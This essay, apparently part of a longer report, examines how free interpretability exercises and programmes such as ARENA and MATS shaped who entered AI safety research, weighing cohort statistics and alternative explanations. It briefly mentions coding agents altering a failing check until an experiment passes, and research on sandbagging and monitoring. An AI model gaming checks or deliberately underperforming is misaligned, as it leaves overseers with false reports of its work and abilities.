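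Coding agents have made a reproduced circuit even weaker evidence of an applicant's skill. It used to show that someone could read the paper and find their own bugs. McDougall now treats Claude Code and a copy of the paper as the obvious alternative to his exercises, so a clean notebook may show little more than that the applicant asked an agent to write it. Nanda advises job seekers to offer evidence that is hard to fake, and thinks a finished, public piece of research is the best kind. An applicant who starts from a reproduction can still stand out by finding a case where the original result fails and explaining why.

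McDougall argues that his exercises still offer tested code, explanations and some practice in scepticism. An agent can write a decent first version of an experiment and a check for it, but if the check fails, the agent may change the check until the experiment passes. In one of the emergent misalignment exercises, learners therefore start with a steering experiment that has already failed and work out what went wrong inside the model.

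## Who entered the field, and how much the teaching material explains

Most people who did these exercises left no record of who they were, because anyone can open a Colab notebook without filling in a form. The evidence about newcomers therefore comes mainly from the small minority who won a place on a funded programme.

### Who got the funded places

ARENA gives more detail about its participants than most programmes. The table covers its three courses between September 2025 and June 2026.

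| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Women | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Current undergraduates | 4 | 1 | 2 at most |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| At least a year as a software engineer | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Already in AI safety | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In its report on the January 2026 course, ARENA called the fall in undergraduates and the rise in women significant changes. With groups this small, both could easily be due to chance. The share of women rose from 22% (six of 27) to 34% (ten of 29), then fell to 27% in the next course.

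The last row overstates the change, because ARENA used different labels for each course. It counted "AI alignment researchers" in 6.0 and "AI safety researchers" in 7.0, but the eight people in 8.0 include some on fellowships and some who had just finished another programme. The increase in doctorates is more credible. ARENA says earlier courses attracted more mid-career software engineers, while 8.0 drew academics from fields as distant as epidemiology and particle physics. On arrival, the 8.0 group rated their PyTorch skill at 4.3 out of 10, lower than either of the previous two groups. ARENA suspects they were more aware of what they didn't know, which is plausible, but they may just have written less code.

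ARENA reports that participants in ARENA 6.0 ranged in age from 18 to 53 and came from countries including Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea. In ARENA 7.0, nearly all participants were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. ARENA lists participants' countries but not how many people came from each, so most could still have been British or American.

MATS has a similar mix of degrees. In winter 2023–24, 28% of its scholars had or were studying for a PhD, 30% a master's, and 38% a bachelor's, while 3% had no college education. A doctorate wasn't necessary, but programming ability helped a great deal. On a standard coding test, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, though MATS could only afford to test some of them.

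### What a laptop was enough for

Almost anyone with a laptop could do the mechanistic interpretability exercises, which are free and run on a borrowed GPU. The programmes that provided teachers, mentors and an income were much harder to get into. ARENA 8.0 had room for fewer than 5% of applicants, and ARENA says that it isn't a true entry-level programme.

ARENA chooses people who program well in Python and seem likely to work on AI safety instead of general AI development. It deliberately advertises in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack groups and its own mailing list. That makes sense for a course with 30 places, but a good programmer who has never come across AI safety probably won't see the advertisement, so participants usually knew about the field before they applied.

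MATS says in its call for autumn 2026 that it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. This has some support, since only 33 of 218 MATS alumni had done another AI safety fellowship first. But applicants without machine learning experience have to compete with many who have it.

Location matters too, even for people who can run every ARENA notebook where they live. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS gave 36 scholars a four-month extension, and nearly half of them worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. Between 30% and 50% of the 16 people who answered MATS's closing survey were worried about visas or geography. They mentioned how few jobs there were outside the San Francisco Bay Area and the lack of a local research community in places such as India.

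### How many worked on interpretability

MATS scholars presented their research over two days at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, and the whole first day was devoted to interpretability. Interpretability of every kind featured in 52% of the presentations and made up 44% of scholars' research. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the presentations. That figure is the most relevant to the practice that TransformerLens spread, and it is very high for one approach among many.

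MATS picks its mentors before its scholars, and Nanda alone had 10 of the 63 scholars that winter. In an earlier programme, most likely the one in summer 2023, only about a fifth of final projects were in mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. Both groups had access to TransformerLens, the 200 problems and ARENA's exercises, so a change this large within about half a year looks more like a change of mentors than a change in what newcomers had learned.

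Scholars also wanted to work on interpretability. When MATS compared the interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 prospective mentors for its next programmes, it was the most popular subject with both groups.

MATS decided that too much of its scholars' research was on interpretability. For summer 2024, it aimed to reduce that share from 44% to 35% and to raise the share on oversight and control from 17% to 27%. But MATS also grew to about 90 scholars that summer, so if it met its target, the equivalent of about 31 scholars worked on interpretability, up from about 28 the winter before.

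The programme has since broadened. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows and 57 mentors across five tracks. By 2026, interpretability was one of seven subjects in the largest track, which also included control, evaluations and red-teaming. MATS defines this track by its method, running experiments on real models. An applicant who has learned to patch activations now competes in the same track as one who has only tested models from the outside.

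### What they did next

MATS has followed its alumni more closely than ARENA has, although its career figures cover every subject it supports.

The most quoted results come from the 36 scholars in the 2024 extension. MATS reports that 75% of them published their research in some form, and that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. These scholars were already a selected group, because they generally needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan to get the extension.

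The 61% comes from a follow-up of only 18 people, half the group, so it must mean 11 of them. The share of the whole group working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31%, if nobody in the other half did, to 81%, if everyone in it did.

The publication figure counts blog posts and code as well as papers, and MATS doesn't make clear whether it is a share of all 36 scholars or of those who answered a survey. MATS says in one place that 57% of the scholars who published had work accepted at a conference, and in another that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. If the first version is right, only about 43% of the cohort had work accepted at a conference.

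Six of the 18 people in the follow-up were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs, and three had no paid position. Almost all the scholars who answered the closing survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and did so, though one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company. It considered the three alumni's unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. That assessment is unusually candid and perhaps a little harsh, since there were more trained researchers than jobs.

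An earlier survey covered the first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS reports that 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The response rate was 46%, so the share among all alumni could have been from 36% to 90%. Alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to respond. Independent work can be precarious. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found it "too stressful" to live on short-term grants.

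In its call for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. It had supported 446 people by then. The autumn call gives the same percentages, but only for alumni who finished before 2025. This is a more sensible group to measure, because MATS had supported over 500 people when that call came out and some had only just left. Both figures come from recruitment notices, but they may still be better than the surveys, because MATS had said that it was using public information to find out where each alumnus worked. If the 80% comes from that search, non-response is less of a worry, though the figure would still depend on who decides what counts as AI safety.

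ARENA's best evidence that it changes people's plans comes from its latest survey, taken at the end of ARENA 8.0. Eighteen of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, including four who called the shift significant. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. The rise was 0.7 points in 6.0 and 0.4 in 7.0, where participants had started out surer. These results don't show that participants moved towards interpretability, because a person can become more confident about AI safety while deciding to work on evaluations.

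Only seven of the 218 MATS alumni had moved directly between ARENA and MATS, in either direction. At least one respondent to the alumni survey learned more machine learning at ARENA after finishing MATS. The count of seven doesn't include people who worked through ARENA's exercises at home. Nanda's scholars did the exercises as part of their training, so the exercises reached far more MATS scholars than the course did.

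### What else could have brought people in

The teaching material appeared at the same time as several other things that could have attracted newcomers. Each would leave somewhat different evidence if it were the main reason people entered the field.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Teaching material | Newcomers choose subjects that have exercises, and move when the exercises change |
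| The rise of language models | All of AI safety grows, whether or not a subject has exercises |
| Grants | The number of entrants follows the money |
| Anthropic's papers | Newcomers change subject after a major paper, before anyone writes exercises on it |
| Nanda's personal reach | Newcomers follow his current opinions, even against his older material |
| Selection | People who narrowly miss a place do about as well as those who get one |

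The first projects closely matched the teaching material. Hackathon entrants searched for circuits related to the IOI circuit, a reader of the 200 problems explained sorting with one attention head, and ARENA still suggests IOI to participants for their capstones. So many people probably would not have chosen GPT-2 small independently.

Evaluations attracted plenty of newcomers without a course, so exercises may not have been necessary. The subject made up 18% of MATS research in winter 2023–24, and probably more the summer before, but ARENA didn't teach a week on it until September 2024. Evaluations may have needed a course less than interpretability did, though, because a beginner can start by asking a chatbot questions, whereas reading its activations takes some instruction.

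Language models can explain much of the growth in numbers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the first interpretability hackathon and shortly before the list of 200 problems, so the dates alone can't separate its effect from that of the teaching material. Applications to ARENA, which rose by more than half between 7.0 and 8.0, offer a slightly better test. Applications for 8.0 were open from 24 February to 8 March 2026, and ARENA released its large set of new exercises around the end of February, so the exercises could have influenced applicants for two weeks at most. Most of the increase must have had another cause, probably the general alarm and excitement about AI.

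The number of funded places depended even more directly on money. In winter 2023–24, MATS had mentors who wanted more scholars than the program could fund. It had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated let it take about 18 more people, over a quarter of the cohort. Better teaching notebooks would not have funded those places. Grants do little to explain what scholars work on, though, unless funders prefer some mentors to others.

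Anthropic's papers probably influenced which problems people found interesting more than the exercises did. The people in Nanda's training that winter held reading groups on four papers, three of them from Anthropic. The newest, on sparse autoencoders, had been out for at most a few months, and the trainees were reading about the method well before it became standard course material. But few people got started through papers as hard as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* alone.

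Nanda's influence is the hardest to separate from that of the material, since he wrote so much of it. He also judged the early hackathons, chose and trained scholars at MATS, and spoke at ARENA. At ARENA 7.0, all three guest speakers in the interpretability week were from his team at Google DeepMind, including Callum McDougall, who had written the exercises. Nanda withdrew his recommendation of the list of 200 problems in July 2024, but at least five people signed up for problems after that. This suggests that the material had some influence apart from his, but it is very little evidence, and few other cases separate the two.

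The most serious alternative explanation is selection, since surveys at the first hackathon and ARENA 8.0 suggested that many participants were already on their way into the field. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without the program. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% expected to do it with one. So perhaps a third of them were going to do alignment research anyway. But 21% would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes. MATS seems to have changed what many of these people did that winter, but it may have changed their careers less, because some would have entered the field a year later without it.

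In the survey of alumni from the first four MATS cohorts, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the figure less informative, since nearly anyone can agree with "possibly". Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

Nanda's stream offers a better way to test this. In winter 2023–24, he trained 30 people and kept 10, while another 14 sat in on the training knowing that they couldn't continue. MATS could compare the papers and jobs of people who narrowly got in with those of people who narrowly missed. Missing out didn't necessarily end someone's involvement. Jay Bailey, who went through the training a year earlier, didn't get a place in the in-person phase but then built the spreadsheet that tracked work on the 200 problems.

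That comparison would measure the value of a mentor, but not of the exercises, because both groups did them. To test the exercises, ARENA could give extra help, such as a weekly call with a teaching assistant, to a randomly chosen half of the people who want to study alone, and ask everyone a year later what they were working on. It wouldn't cost much. Until someone does this, the case that the exercises explain how newcomers began is strong, the case that they explain why newcomers picked interpretability is weaker, and the case that they explain how many newcomers there were is weakest.

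### The interpretability research that came before

Academics who study language had been looking inside neural networks for years before TransformerLens, and some of them felt that the newcomers ignored their work. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) trace this split in *Mechanistic?*, which distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it makes a causal claim about how a model works. In the broader technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense refers to the community that grew up alongside the older one in natural language processing. People also use the word for interpretability research as a whole. Some of the older academic work meets the narrow technical definition, while some of the newer community's work doesn't.

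A newcomer could miss earlier work on activation patching, for example. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues set individual neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 to the values they would have had on a different input, then measured whether the model leaned towards "he" or "she". This is essentially the operation that beginners learned from TransformerLens two years later. In their prize-winning hackathon entry of January 2023, Mathwin and Corlouer also studied how GPT-2 chooses between the two pronouns, but they were looking for a whole circuit rather than a measure of bias.

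The beginners' material did little to correct this. None of the four papers in Nanda's MATS reading groups came from the older academic tradition. The 2022 list of problems left out linear probes, which researchers in natural language processing had used heavily. A beginner who had read the older literature would also have known its warnings, for example that a successful probe doesn't show how the model reaches its answer, because a probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses.

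The newcomers have a decent defence. The IOI paper tried to explain an entire behaviour, from input to output, and then looked for ways its explanation failed. Earlier studies of single heads or layers had rarely attempted that. Newcomers also used academic work when they came across it. Hoelscher-Obermaier's team tested ROME with the code of its academic inventors, and Foote used BERT. The problem for beginners was mostly that methods scattered over conference papers were harder to find than those with a notebook and a friendly forum. That problem seems to be shrinking. ARENA was teaching linear probes by September 2025, and that year's large review of open problems had authors from universities as well as companies.

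Still, how research is packaged for teaching determines what beginners think the field consists of. Someone who learned only from the notebooks could reasonably have believed that the field began with Anthropic.

### People who might have done other safety work

A separate complaint is that interpretability took talented people away from more useful safety research. MATS took this seriously and worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the entire field. In early 2024 it estimated that the field had about 500 technical safety researchers, and it was training about 60 people at a time. The worry was justified, since MATS had about 28 people's worth of interpretability research that winter, equal to more than 5% of the field's technical safety researchers.

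Most of the scholars who told MATS what they would otherwise have done didn't expect to have an alignment mentor, so control or oversight didn't necessarily lose 28 people. Some would have been at ordinary technology companies, and a would-be interpretability researcher who finds no place may well stay at one. Mentors also can't switch subjects at will. Nanda, for example, would not have been nearly as good at supervising 10 scholars on scalable oversight.

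The skills also transfer to some extent. Joseph Bloom, the former maintainer of TransformerLens, became Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS says his team studies whether people can monitor AI systems and keep control of them, and has published on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This is close to the work the critics wanted more people to do. MATS uses Bloom in its publicity because he is an exceptional case, but ARENA's newer exercises on deception and misalignment prepare people for similar work.

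These replies don't fully answer the complaint. Applicants' interests depended partly on what they could already study, and for two years interpretability had by far the best free exercises. An undergraduate choosing a first project in 2023 could download a notebook for finding induction heads, but would have had to start with the papers to work on scalable oversight.
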